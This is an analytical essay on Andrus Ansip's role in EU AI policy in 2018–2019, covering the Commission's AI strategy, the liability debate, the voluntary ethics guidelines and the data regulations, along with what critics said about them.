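# Andrus Ansip on AI regulation and innovation as European Commissioner, 2018–2019

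## Ansip's office and the EU's first AI strategy

Andrus Ansip is an Estonian politician who served as the European Commission's Vice-President for the Digital Single Market from November 2014 to July 2019. The Commission is the EU's executive and the only body that may formally propose most EU laws. Ansip supervised the EU's first strategy on artificial intelligence (AI), which the Commission published in April 2018. He argued in public that people had to trust AI before they would use it, that ethics guidelines could help build that trust, and that Europe needed more investment and more usable data. The Commission did not plan to propose an AI law during the rest of its term. In April 2021 the next Commission, under Ursula von der Leyen, proposed the AI Act, a binding regulation that places stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. Ansip, by then a member of the European Parliament, voted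 on the act.

The articles Ansip signed and his answers to journalists are the best guide to his own thinking, though staff may well have helped with the articles. Commission press releases also quote him, but press offices usually draft such quotations, which mostly reflect the position the Commission wanted to present. The commissioners adopted the strategy papers collectively, and Ansip shared responsibility for them.

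### A vice-president without a department

Ansip trained as a chemist and worked in banking and investment before he became mayor of Tartu in 1998 and prime minister of Estonia in 2005, a post he held for nine years. Quartz's 2015 profile *Europe wants to be the world's leading tech power* singled out two digital measures from his time as prime minister. One was an electronic identity that let citizens identify themselves online, and the other was the "once-only" principle, under which the state may ask a citizen for a piece of information only once and its offices must then get it from each other. Ansip hoped to extend the principle to the whole EU.

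Jean-Claude Juncker, who became Commission president in 2014, placed a layer of vice-presidents above the other commissioners. Blackman and Renda (2014), in *The New Juncker Commission*, called this hierarchy a major innovation and thought it mattered especially for digital policy, because Juncker had split that portfolio between Ansip and an ordinary commissioner. In his *Mission letter* (2014), Juncker told Ansip to steer the work of seven commissioners and represent the Commission on digital matters. As a general rule, Juncker would also put a new initiative on the Commission's agenda only if a vice-president had recommended it. An AI law in 2018 would therefore have needed a vice-president as its sponsor, and Ansip was the obvious choice.

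Ansip could not have produced such a law alone. A vice-president relied mainly on departments that reported to other commissioners. Juncker also gave a special say to the First Vice-President, who oversaw the quality of regulation, and to the vice-president for the budget. He wanted the EU to take the "least burdensome approach" wherever it acted. The commissioners then decided together on proposals, which became law only if Parliament and the member states' ministers agreed.

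Ansip worked on AI with three colleagues. Mariya Gabriel became Commissioner for Digital Economy and Society in July 2017, taking over a post that Ansip had held alongside his own in the first half of that year, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *President Juncker temporarily assigns the Digital Economy and Society portfolio to Vice-President* recorded. Juncker's *Mission Letter* to Gabriel (2017) put her under Ansip's coordination for Digital Single Market projects but gave her the directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, the department with most of the digital expertise. Elżbieta Bieńkowska, also on the team Ansip coordinated, held the portfolio for industry and the internal market. Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, was not on Juncker's original list for that team, although much of the money in the AI strategy came from the EU's research programme, Horizon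 2020. Ansip could therefore speak for the strategy, but other commissioners ran the staff and the main budget line behind it.

The Digital Single Market was the programme for removing national barriers to online trade, services and data. Juncker hoped it would bring up to €250 billion of additional growth over the Commission's term. Ansip's favourite target was geo-blocking, the practice of refusing online customers because of the country they live in. He told Quartz that a shop which refused foreigners' credit cards in person would cause a scandal, and that he saw no reason to accept the same thing on a website. Much of the programme was legislation. By October 2018, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Vice-President Ansip in Tallinn for the Digital Summit*, he was pointing out that more than two-thirds of the Commission's proposals had been agreed and pressing governments to settle the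 rest, including e-privacy, cybersecurity and copyright. His support for these laws suggests that his caution about AI rules did not come from a general dislike of regulation. The laws mostly replaced 28 sets of national rules with one, rather than placing new duties on a young technology.

### Robots, liability and "heavy-handed" rules

Ansip's starting position on AI appears in a short article on robotics from November 2016. Ansip (2016) wrote in *Beyond the 21st century* that regulation had to guarantee privacy, safety and the protection of personal data, but that "it must not be so heavy-handed as to stifle innovation". He also wanted laws to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology. He expected some jobs to disappear and others to emerge, but thought it was too early to know the balance. He expected Europe to be short of more than 800,000 information-technology workers by 2020.

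The sentence about heavy-handed rules is limited evidence of Ansip's views because it is hard to disagree with. He named no rule that he thought too heavy and no gap that he wanted to fill. The article's emphasis is more informative. Most of it concerns markets, research money and industrial strength, while only one sentence is devoted to "ethical, legal and safety issues". The risk he spelled out was that Europe would miss the economic opportunity.

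Three months later Parliament asked for something more concrete. Its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution of 16 February drafted by the Luxembourg socialist Mady Delvaux, called on the Commission to propose legislation on the legal questions that robots and AI would raise over the next 10 to 15 years, starting with liability. Under the EU's product liability directive of 1985, an injured person has to prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them. MEPs doubted that this would work for a robot that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because it could hurt someone without having a manufacturing defect, and in a way that nobody could have foreseen.

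The European Parliament left the choice of remedy open and asked the Commission to study two models. Under strict liability, a victim need only show that the robot's harmful functioning caused the damage. Under a risk-management approach, responsibility falls on whoever was best placed to reduce the risk. MEPs also listed compulsory insurance of the kind car owners buy, a compensation fund for uninsured cases, a register of advanced robots and a European agency for robotics and AI. Headlines focused on the possibility of eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons", which would make the robots themselves responsible for making good the damage. For the present, the resolution placed responsibility on humans.

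Accounts of the vote differ. EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) and the German broadcaster DW give the count as 396 to 123, while the European Parliament's own procedural summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138. The majority was comfortable on either count, but the vote did not bind the Commission, which could refuse to propose a law as long as it gave reasons.

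MEPs also warned repeatedly against stifling innovation, so Ansip's formula does not distinguish him from them. The dispute was over whether to begin drafting a law. In Greens/EFA's *EU Commission must create a legal framework* (2017), Max Andersson, speaking for the Greens, said the existing framework was "not good enough" and called for concrete proposals. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* reported that, in the debate before the vote, the centre-right MEP Michał Boni said it was not the time for strong regulation and recommended codes of conduct. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal from Ansip's own party, objected to both strict liability and electronic personality, arguing that people would stop taking responsibility for the robots they used.

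Although Ansip held both digital portfolios that month, Moedas answered for the Commission. He told MEPs that EU rules on machinery, product safety and personal data already covered robots, and that the Commission was evaluating the liability directive and consulting on whether to change it. According to The Parliament Magazine, he said testing and experience would then help the EU design a suitable legal framework. The following year's strategy took the same approach of gathering evidence first and legislating later, if at all.

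### The Communication of April 2018

In October 2017 the EU's heads of state and government asked the European Commission for a European approach to AI. The Commission published it on 25 April 2018 as *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a Communication in three parts. A Communication is a Commission policy paper that announces plans and has no legal force.

The first concerns investment and the use of AI across the economy. The Commission promised to raise its own AI research spending to about €1.5 billion for 2018–2020, as a contribution to a public and private target of €20 billion, and announced measures to make more data available. It was more worried about Europe's ordinary firms than about its laboratories. In 2017 only 10% of small and medium-sized companies used big data analytics, against 25% of large ones. The Commission therefore planned an "AI-on-demand platform" with tools,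 data and computing power, which companies could reach through more than 400 existing advice centres. A maker of metal car parts, for instance, could ask its regional centre to send experts to the factory to suggest where AI might help, with EU money covering part of the cost.

The second part deals with jobs and education. The European Commission expected AI to affect lower-skilled work more than earlier digital technology had, but gave no figure for the jobs at stake. It offered retraining schemes for occupations at risk and internships in digital skills. It also planned to extend a fund for workers whose jobs move abroad to those who lose their jobs to automation. Member states control education and labour policy, so the Commission could do little more than provide funding, study the issues and encourage action.

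In the third part, on the ethical and legal framework, the Commission announced ethics guidelines and research into explainability, which means being able to explain to people how an AI system reached a decision. It wrote that people should know whether they are dealing with a machine, and that designers should consider how users could reach a human or have a decision corrected. It said self-regulation could supply "a first set of benchmarks", but public authorities remained responsible for making the rules fit the EU's values. The Commission would review existing laws "if necessary".

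The strategy promised two documents on liability by mid-2019, guidance on interpreting the product liability directive in light of new technology and a report on possible gaps in the liability and safety rules for AI, robotics and connected devices. This was modest compared with Parliament's request. Guidance can clarify what "defect" means for a product that changes after sale, but it cannot remove the victim's burden of proving the defect, because the directive itself imposes it. Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence* reported that industry and trade unions received the strategy fairly well, while the consumer organisation BEUC wanted more concrete action on liability and safety. BEUC was right on one narrow point, since the strategy did not immediately change what an injured consumer could do.

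### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, was the main reason the Commission could say that AI was already under binding rules. It began to apply on 25 May 2018. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating it when Ansip took office, and Juncker had asked him to oversee the end of the talks.

Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, such as a name, a phone's movements or a medical scan filed under a patient number. The law does not cover truly anonymous data. An organisation needs a legal ground to use personal data. Consent is the best known, but other grounds include a contract, a legal obligation or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. The organisation has to state its purpose and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose, a rule called purpose limitation.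 Under data minimisation, it may use only the data that the purpose requires. People can ask to see their data, have mistakes corrected and, in many cases, have the data erased. National authorities enforce these rules and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Some GDPR provisions apply directly to AI. If a bank's software rejects a loan application and no employee takes part in the decision, the applicant can invoke a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions, including explicit consent. The bank must also give the applicant what the European Commission summarised as "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR also requires developers to build data protection into a system from the start, and it guarantees that personal data can move freely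 between EU countries. It does not regulate the safety of robots or determine who pays when an AI system injures someone without misusing any personal data.

### A question about robot rights

At the launch of the strategy, a journalist asked Ansip whether robots would take over in Brussels and have human rights. He replied that he owned a robot, which was cleaning his apartment as he spoke. "I don't think my vacuum cleaner has to get human rights," he said, according to Embling's Euronews report, *I won't be replaced by robot vacuum cleaner, quips EU commissioner*. He also did not expect it to do his job better than he did.

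The question had a serious background, since Parliament had raised electronic personality the year before. MEPs had proposed that status as a way of paying for damage, and their proposal never included human rights for machines. Ansip's vacuum cleaner joke dismissed the idea of such rights but didn't address who would pay for damage. His colleagues gave the same answer more seriously. Agence Europe reported Bieńkowska as saying that robots would never be treated as humans, and Gabriel as saying that humans would stay in command. One joke is weak evidence of Ansip's broader views, but it fits the 2016 article, in which robots inspect pipelines, help surgeons and raise productivity, and the author shows no interest in what they might become.

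### The Coordinated Plan of December 2018

National governments held most of the money and nearly all of the powers over education, so the strategy depended on them. The Commission spent the second half of 2018 negotiating with the member states, Norway and Switzerland, and published the resulting *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) on 7 December. The parties would review the plan every year and expected that it might run until 2027.

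The Commission encouraged every member state to have a national AI strategy, or an AI chapter in a wider one, by mid-2019. Five already had a dedicated strategy: France, Finland, Sweden, Germany and the United Kingdom. The Commission also planned funding for the general aims it had set out in April. It intended to spend €50 million in 2020 on networks of research centres. The next EU budget would provide about €1.5 billion for sites where companies could test AI products in realistic conditions and €700 million for advanced digital skills, but Parliament and the member states still had to approve those two sums. Governments decided what their strategies contained, and the plan set no penalty for a country that didn't produce one.

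The European Commission again chose to study the law before changing it. It would assess whether existing legislation suited AI and discuss with governments the use of regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority relaxes certain requirements while a company tries out a product. It adopted "ethics by design", the principle that developers should consider ethical and legal requirements from the beginning, and undertook to write it into its calls for research proposals. This gave the principle some force, but only over applicants for EU research money. The only compulsion the Commission suggested on the use of AI was that banks and producers of radioactive materials might have to use certain AI products for public security.

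The press releases for the two documents each carry a statement in Ansip's name. The April statement, in the European Commission's *Artificial intelligence*, covered investment and support for researchers and companies. The December statement, in the European Commission's *Member States and Commission to work together to boost artificial intelligence* (2018), covered pooling health data and coordinating investment, and ended with "AI is not a nice-to-have, it is about our future". Neither statement mentions liability or legislation. Gabriel's statement in the December release refers to safeguarding trust and respecting ethical values, but this difference may only reflect a press office dividing up the themes. The Commission's report on gaps in the liability rules was still due in mid-2019, and Ansip left office on 1 July of that year.

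## Ethics guidelines before binding rules

While the Commission studied the liability rules, it relied on existing law and new, voluntary ethics guidelines to deal with the other risks of AI. Ansip defended the guidelines by arguing that people use AI only if they trust it, and that they trust it if its makers respect privacy and avoid bias. Companies that build such AI should therefore sell more, giving Europe an edge over its competitors. If that is right, companies have a commercial reason to behave well, and the EU can start with voluntary guidelines and see later whether it needs a law. Ansip made the points about trust and competition in public between March 2018 and April 2019, but his view on the timing of a law is harder to establish.

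### What Ansip said about trust and explanation

On 9 March 2018 the Commission announced that it would set up an expert group on AI. In its press release, Ansip said that, as always with technology, "trust is a must". His December statement on the draft guidelines, which appeared in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Have your say*, was more specific. He said that people had to trust AI systems before they would accept and use them, and that to trust them, people had to know that the systems respected their privacy and did not make biased decisions.

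Ansip made the commercial case for ethical AI on 8 April 2019, when the expert group published the final guidelines. In the European Commission's press release, he said the ethical side of AI was "not a luxury feature or an add-on", because society could benefit fully from technology only if people trusted it. He called ethical AI "a win-win proposition that can become a competitive advantage for Europe".

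All of these statements come from press releases. The phrase "win-win proposition" in the last one also appears in the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Communication issued the same day. The Commission added that respect for fundamental rights was essential in itself, whereas Ansip's statement mentioned only the benefits.

In reports of two meetings in 2018, Ansip presented ethics as something to address alongside wider use of AI, and gave no sign that it might be a reason to slow down. In March he addressed the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and civil society groups. Eunews' *La Commissione Ue sostiene uno sviluppo etico dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2018) reported that he wanted those groups and public authorities to work together to develop AI ethically. But much of his speech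 was about the single market and the difficulty European start-ups had in getting data. On 18 June he chaired a meeting with 12 philosophical and secular organisations. The European Commission's minutes, *High-Level Meeting with philosophical and non-confessional organisations* (2018), record that he put access to data at the centre of the strategy and wanted companies, public bodies and ordinary people to use more AI, given the competition from China and the US. He said that ethics had to be discussed at the same time.

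Ansip also limited what companies would have to reveal. "Algorithmic transparency doesn't mean [platforms] have to publish their algorithms," he said in an April 2018 Politico article excerpted in Currier's *In global AI race, Europe pins hopes on ethics*. He wanted algorithmic decisions to be explainable. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that her existing debts had counted most against her, while keeping its software secret.

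### How far Ansip opposed an early law

Ansip does not appear to have said publicly that an AI law would be premature, so his preference for guidelines first is inferred from policy. The firmest evidence comes from Roberto Viola, director-general of the Commission's digital department, which reported to Gabriel. According to Petitjean's *Roberto Viola defends Commission's strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs*, Viola told MEPs on the industry committee on 16 May 2018 that the department planned no AI legislation before the Juncker Commission's term ended in autumn 2019. Viola was describing a work programme, not Ansip's opinion, but Ansip was well placed to ask for an AI law if he had wanted one urgently.

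The Commission had settled on this order early. In March 2018, before the expert group existed, Agence Europe's *No revolution expected for European artificial intelligence strategy* described a leaked draft of the strategy that already contained an ethics charter and the two documents on liability.

Another, less principled explanation is that the Commission was running out of time. It had about 18 months left in May 2018, and Ansip was still trying to get many of his earlier proposals through Parliament and the member states. The next Commission would probably have inherited any complicated new bill.

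Ansip usually argued for EU laws on the grounds that start-ups, unlike large global companies, could not cope with 28 sets of national rules. He made this case to the Economic and Social Committee, according to EU Reporter's *#EESC backs Commissioner Ansip's outline of forthcoming #ArtificialIntelligence strategy*. That argument would have supported an EU law on AI once national governments began to pass their own. It was not yet pressing in 2018, when several governments were working on ethics codes or principles instead, so common EU guidelines were a natural response.

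### How the experts wrote the guidelines

The Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group in June 2018. Its 52 members included academics, trade unionists, consumer advocates and company representatives. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group had six months from its first meeting to write a draft and three more to revise it, while also preparing a second report with policy recommendations. It published the draft on 18 December 2018, received comments from more than 500 people and organisations, and met nine times before adopting the final text.

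Members disagreed most about whether to list artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can, among the ethical risks. They argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting. They agreed more easily on other changes. The draft had referred to trustworthy AI "made in Europe", but commenters wanted the same standards for imported systems. Commenters also asked what developers should do when two principles conflict. The experts replied that some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be compromised, and that developers should not proceed with a system in its planned form if no acceptable trade-off exists.

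Commenters also complained that the draft blurred the difference between ethics and law. A small legal task force reviewed the text, and the experts redefined trustworthy AI as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Under this definition, a company that broke data protection law could not call its AI trustworthy, even if it followed the ethical principles.

The experts began with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these they derived seven requirements.

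| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed choices of their own, and humans supervise the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is accurate and reliable, resists attacks and has a fallback plan |
| Privacy and data governance | People control their own data, and developers check data for errors and bias |
| Transparency | Developers document data and methods, explain decisions where possible and tell users that they are dealing with AI |
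| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Developers guard against unfair bias and make the system accessible to people with disabilities |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Developers consider effects on the environment, social life and democracy |
| Accountability | Auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress |

Developers were expected to apply these requirements more strictly when the stakes were higher. The European Commission said, for example, that an AI system that recommends an unsuitable book needs less supervision than one that might misdiagnose cancer. The requirements created no new legal duties, though existing laws on safety and personal data already covered parts of them.

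The guidelines end with an assessment list, a set of questions that organisations can use to check their systems against each requirement. The experts had wanted to try the list on a few real uses before publishing it but ran out of time. Instead, from June 2019 the Commission invited companies, public authorities and researchers to use the list and report problems, and the experts were to revise it in early 2020. They turned the final version into a web-based self-assessment tool, as described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Commission welcomes final Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

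The pilot was a sensible way to collect feedback on whether developers could work with the list. But the Commission did not design it to measure whether customers trusted or bought the products of companies that used the list, so it could not show whether Ansip's argument was right.

### Whether ethics and explanation produce trust

Eline Chivot was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which Meyer (2019), in *Europe Thinks Ethics Is the Key to Winning the A.I. Race*, described as a prominent US tech-industry lobbying group. She liked the pilot, which she contrasted with the EU's habit of regulating first. But she rejected the argument's premise that AI was inherently untrustworthy, and said there was no evidence that the public would trust AI only if someone could explain it.

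Her director, Daniel Castro, expanded on the objection later that year in *Europe will be left behind if it focuses on ethics*. He argued that most patients care more about whether an AI diagnosis is accurate than about whether the system can explain it. He also cited a worldwide Ipsos survey in which only 12% of the people who distrusted the internet used technical tools, such as virtual private networks, to protect their data.

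The survey figure counts against the claim that people use only what they trust, because people who distrust the internet evidently keep using it. It is weaker evidence that they don't care about privacy, since many may not know how to set up a private network or may doubt that it would help. Trust probably matters most when people can easily refuse a product, and much less when everyone they know already uses it. Even if people in more trusting countries were found to use more AI, trust might not be the cause, since people may come to trust a technology by using it.

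A more serious difficulty is that many people affected by AI never choose it. A bank decides whether to buy credit-scoring software, and can use it even if a loan applicant distrusts it. By Ansip's argument, the bank has little commercial reason to treat the applicant well, although she needs protection more than someone choosing a music app.

Castro's contrast is partly mistaken about accuracy, because the experts included it in their requirement for robustness and safety. A conflict remains if the most accurate system is also the hardest to explain. According to Petitjean, in *“Prudent” guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*, the experts said the amount of explanation should depend on the context and on how serious a wrong result would be. Cancer diagnosis would then require a good deal of explanation, although Castro thought patients there would rather have accuracy.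 He may well be right about patients, but a doctor deciding whether to overrule the system has more use for an explanation.

Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Delft University of Technology, criticised the policy from the other side. She told Politico that "transparency of AI is more than just making the algorithm transparent" (TU Delft, *Virginia Dignum in Politico about AI Ethics*, 2018). In her view, companies should also disclose what data they used to train a system, what data it uses to make decisions, how they collected the data, and where humans took part in the process.

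Ansip was right that publishing code is not the same as explaining a decision, and Dignum's point does not directly contradict him. A rejected loan applicant may learn very little from code alone, but a short explanation from the bank may not reveal that the training data contained few people like her. To find that out, someone outside the bank needs the kind of information Dignum listed. The experts moved partway towards Dignum's position by asking developers to document how they gathered and labelled data and to let auditors assess their systems. They did not ask companies to publish everything, and they asked for explanations only "to the extent possible". The guidelines were voluntary, so a company could also refuse an audit.

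### Whether ethics is a competitive advantage

Chivot called it "a losing strategy" to seek global dominance in AI through ethics rather than through "value and accuracy". Chivot and Castro (2019) had already criticised the Commission's research centre in February for naively putting values ahead of winning the race with the US and China. Castro told Politico in March that a more ethical racing driver still loses if his car is slower, as quoted in ITIF's *Europe’s Silver Bullet in Global AI battle* (2019).

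In his later article Castro quoted Ansip's "win-win" sentence and gave three reasons for rejecting it. He saw little demand for ethical AI. In a survey by his own centre, only 19% of Americans said they would pay more for a smart toaster certified as "ethical by design". He pointed out that other countries, including the US and China, also had ethical principles. And he doubted that Europeans were better at ethical AI. At a leading research conference on fairness and transparency in machine learning, held in Stockholm in 2018, 5% of the authors were European and 85% American.

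The toaster survey is poor evidence about Europe because it asked Americans about a low-risk product. A hospital buying diagnostic software might answer differently. The conference figures are more embarrassing for the Commission, though they measure research, not product quality. Castro's point about other countries seems to me the strongest of the three, because a company gains no advantage from principles that its competitors can also publish.

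The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reported that Françoise Soulié-Fogelman, a member of the expert group who supported the policy, wanted technical standards and a recognised stamp so that buyers could tell European products with ethics built in from unlabelled American or Chinese ones. This would fix a weakness in Ansip's argument. Customers cannot see whether a company has followed voluntary guidelines, so a careless company can make the same promises as a careful one. However, a label helps only if someone independent checks the product, and the 2019 guidelines came with a self-assessment.

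Castro also attacked a stronger claim than Ansip's, writing as if Brussels expected to lead the world in AI "simply by creating the most ethical AI systems". Ansip had said that ethics *can become* an advantage, and the strategy he supervised also included research funding and support for companies. In IAPP's *EU high-level expert group to recommend ethical use of AI*, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who chaired the expert group, likewise described ethics and competitiveness as "intertwined".

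Later events fit Castro's forecast better than Ansip's hope. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the US and China as racing ahead in AI while Europe focused on ethics and regulation. But the ethics guidelines are unlikely to have held Europe back much, because companies did not have to follow them. Ulnicane also noted in *Artificial intelligence in the European Union* that the EU was already worried about lagging behind North America and Asia when it began its AI policy. Europe's smaller investment is a more obvious explanation for the gap. Ansip's side, however, lacks evidence that European companies won customers because their AI was more ethical.

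### Industry influence and the case for binding rules

Consumer advocates worried more about who had written the guidelines than about the race. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, a member of the expert group, said it had too many industry representatives and had therefore sidelined possible harms from AI, according to Meyer. Google, IBM and SAP had representatives in the group. IBM endorsed the guidelines and said it had played an integral part in shaping them, Computable reported.

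Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, publicly called the outcome ethics-washing, which means using ethical principles to avoid binding regulation.

Smuha rejected the charge. The group worked by consensus, so no subgroup could impose its views, and every member signed the final text although each had the right to write a dissent. On the most controversial points, such as artificial general intelligence, members often did not split by industry, academia and civil society. She also thought it unfair to blame the experts for producing voluntary guidelines, since the Commission had asked for them. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and the Commission had never declared a moratorium on new ones.

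Her defence of the experts is fairly convincing, but consensus also allowed companies to hold out against passages they disliked, even as it prevented them from dictating the text. The argument about the mandate places responsibility on the Commission, and so partly on Ansip. Existing law did not settle the matter either, because the Commission was still looking for gaps in it.

The best evidence for Smuha's view of the guidelines as one step towards regulation is the group's second report, published on 26 June 2019. The experts called on the EU to explore binding rules for the most worrying uses of AI. For systems that could significantly affect people's lives, they wanted it to consider compulsory record-keeping, auditability and oversight before use. A group that had written ethics guidelines to prevent a law would not have recommended this. The report is weaker evidence about Ansip, who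 left office five days later and never had to decide whether to act on it.

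## Data, the GDPR and competition with the United States and China

Ansip was more willing to use binding law on data than on AI. He thought European developers had too little data to train AI, and in 2018 he helped pass a regulation that stopped governments from requiring most non-personal data to stay within their borders. He also insisted that Europe could build a data economy without weakening the GDPR, a view the Commission partly abandoned in 2025.

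### Why Ansip put data first

Most current AI systems learn from examples. To build one that detects cancer, developers collect thousands of scans with diagnoses confirmed by doctors. The software predicts a diagnosis for each scan, and the training procedure adjusts it to reduce its errors. If all the scans come from one hospital, the software may learn quirks of that hospital's scanner instead of signs of disease, so developers want scans from many places.

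When the Commission presented a set of data proposals in April 2018, Ansip said that Europe would not make the most of AI without data, according to European Interest's *Brussels’ outlines new plans to boost data sharing in EU*. In his December statement on the Coordinated Plan, quoted by the European Commission, he called data "the raw material for AI". Both statements come from press material. He was blunter when answering MEPs in a debate on 3 October 2018. He said the data economy, including AI, "is nonsense without data", according to the European Parliament's verbatim record, *Fluxul liber al datelor fără caracter personal în Uniunea Europeană* (2018).

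In the same speech, Ansip said he was worried about Chinese developers, who had 1.3 billion images for building face recognition, and about Google, Amazon and Facebook, which had huge data sets of their own. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM also provided half of the cloud services in Europe, which in his view gave them still more data to "teach their computers". If a country closed off one data set, a global company would hardly notice, but a European start-up might have nothing else to use. By his count, 21 member states had 56 different data localisation rules, which require companies or public bodies to store or process data inside the country.

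Ansip went too far on cloud services. Under the GDPR, a company that stores files for a hospital may not simply use the patients' data to train its own products. But his broader point about the platforms was sound, because a search engine or social network collects data from its users in its ordinary business, while a new company has to find its data elsewhere.

### The free-flow regulation

Ansip had been campaigning against data localisation for years. In November 2016 he spent the first ten minutes of an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, on the harm it did. His example was the Swedish manufacturer Scania, which wanted to connect 200,000 trucks to study driving habits and save fuel. He asked whether the company would have to build a data centre in every member state, including "my little Estonia". He also compared keeping data on a basement server to keeping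 cash under a pillow, because he expected a professional cloud provider to protect the data better.

The Commission proposed a regulation in September 2017. In the Commission's press release *State of the Union 2017*, Ansip described Europe's digital economy as "strongly split along closed national lines". Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal in June 2018, and the regulation applied from May 2019, according to Bird & Bird's *Big Data & Issues & Opportunities*.

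The regulation covers non-personal data, such as sales figures, product designs or readings from factory machines. Governments may no longer require companies to keep such data in the country unless public security justifies it. In return, tax offices and other authorities keep their right to inspect data that companies store in another member state, and may penalise companies that refuse access. The regulation also encourages cloud providers to write codes of conduct that make it easier for customers to switch to a competitor, so Ansip relied partly on self-regulation even in a binding law. The strict duties fell mainly on governments, whereas an AI law would have placed them on developers.

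Ansip called localisation rules "signs of protectionism" in WiredGov's *Digital Single Market* (2018), a reprint of the Commission's announcement of the deal. Governments had other motives too. Ermert (2018) noted that demand for such rules had grown after Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance. In the October debate, the French far-right MEP Jean-Luc Schaffhauser objected that the regulation would turn member states into digital colonies of foreign multinationals. Localisation rules would do little to prevent that, because an American company can build a data centre in France. Still, the concern about dependence was reasonable, and Ansip's own figure for the American share of the cloud market supports it. The regulation allows both small European providers and Amazon to serve several countries from one data centre.

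A more basic limitation for AI is that the regulation determines where a company may keep its data but gives nobody else a right to use them. An Estonian start-up can now store its files in Portugal, but it still can't train software on a German manufacturer's machine readings unless the manufacturer agrees. Ansip knew this and told MEPs that the EU still had to update its rules on public-sector information and encourage companies to share data.

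The official estimates of the benefits were inconsistent. After Parliament's vote, Ansip and Gabriel said in a joint statement, reprinted in WiredGov's *New EU rules facilitating the free flow of non-personal data* (2018), that EU GDP could be 4%, or €739 billion, higher by 2020. But in April the Commission had estimated the total value of the European data economy in 2020 at €739 billion, up from €300 billion in 2016, if governments adopted the right policies. Anna Maria Corazza Bildt, who steered the regulation through Parliament, put its contribution at €8 billion a year, which is a much more plausible estimate for one law.

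### Public-sector data and cancer scans

To improve access to data, the Commission started with what public bodies held. In April 2018 it proposed revising the directive on public-sector information so that companies could reuse more of this data, including for commercial purposes, and pay less for it. For example, a small firm developing software to predict traffic jams could train it on a road authority's records without first building its own network of sensors. The EU adopted the revised directive in June 2019. It was also binding law, and it did more than the free-flow regulation to give start-ups data to train on. American companies could reuse the data too, but firms with little data of their own probably benefited more.

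The Commission planned a round table on how private companies might share their data with public authorities, but it did not propose obliging them to do so.

Health was Ansip's main example of pooling data. In his December statement he said that member states had agreed to combine data in sectors such as healthcare "to improve cancer diagnosis and treatment". A country the size of Estonia may see only a handful of cases of a rare tumour each year, too few to train reliable software. If hospitals in 20 countries contribute their scans and confirmed diagnoses, developers have far more examples, from different machines and groups of patients. They can also set aside scans from a few hospitals to test whether the software works on new patients.

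However, patients' scans are personal data, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection. Ansip's best example of what pooled data could do therefore fell outside his free-flow regulation, as did the Chinese face images he mentioned to MEPs. The GDPR governed much of the data that matters most to AI.

### Whether the GDPR holds back AI

In the 2016 interview, Ansip told IAPP that there was "no contradiction" between protecting privacy and free data flows, and called the GDPR "a remarkable step forward". He was not worried that it would be too onerous, but he thought companies sometimes seemed afraid to use data because public discussion focused so much on protecting it. In March 2018 he told the Economic and Social Committee that the GDPR would help to harmonise the rules for everyone, EU Reporter recorded. In October he assured MEPs that the free-flow regulation left the GDPR "completely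 untouched".

He was right that one European privacy law makes it easier to move personal data between countries than 28 national laws do. But this doesn't settle whether developers may collect large amounts of personal data and use them for something new, as machine learning often requires. In *AI Has a Big Privacy Problem*, published the day the GDPR began to apply, Meyer (2018) quoted an internet law academic who thought big data was "completely opposed to the basis of data protection".

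The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that had criticised the Commission's ethics policy, argued for reforming the GDPR. *The Impact of the EU’s New Data Protection Regulation on AI* (Wallace and Castro, 2018) warned two months before the GDPR applied that it would put European companies at a disadvantage. *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR* (Chivot and Castro, 2019) proposed five changes. In contrast, a study for the European Parliament, *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence* (Sartor, 2020), acknowledged the tension between the GDPR and AI but argued that the law needed no major changes.

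The GDPR's purpose limitation principle restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes, such as training software on a scan that a hospital took to treat a patient. Chivot and Castro objected that organisations often cannot know in advance what their data will be useful for, and wanted the EU to allow reuse that poses minimal risk to the people concerned. Sartor replied, in effect, that the GDPR already leaves room for this. It forbids only incompatible new purposes, and it generally treats statistical research as compatible. He thought the law should usually permit using a patient's data to learn general patterns, but he distinguished this from using them to draw conclusions about that patient.

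The think tank's proposal would have allowed an organisation to reuse data it already held, but not to pass them to another organisation. The odd consequence for Ansip's argument was that Google could have done more with its own users' data, while a start-up with no users would have gained little. Hospitals that wanted to pool scans would have needed another proposal in the same report, which would have let an independent body authorise uses of data in the public interest.

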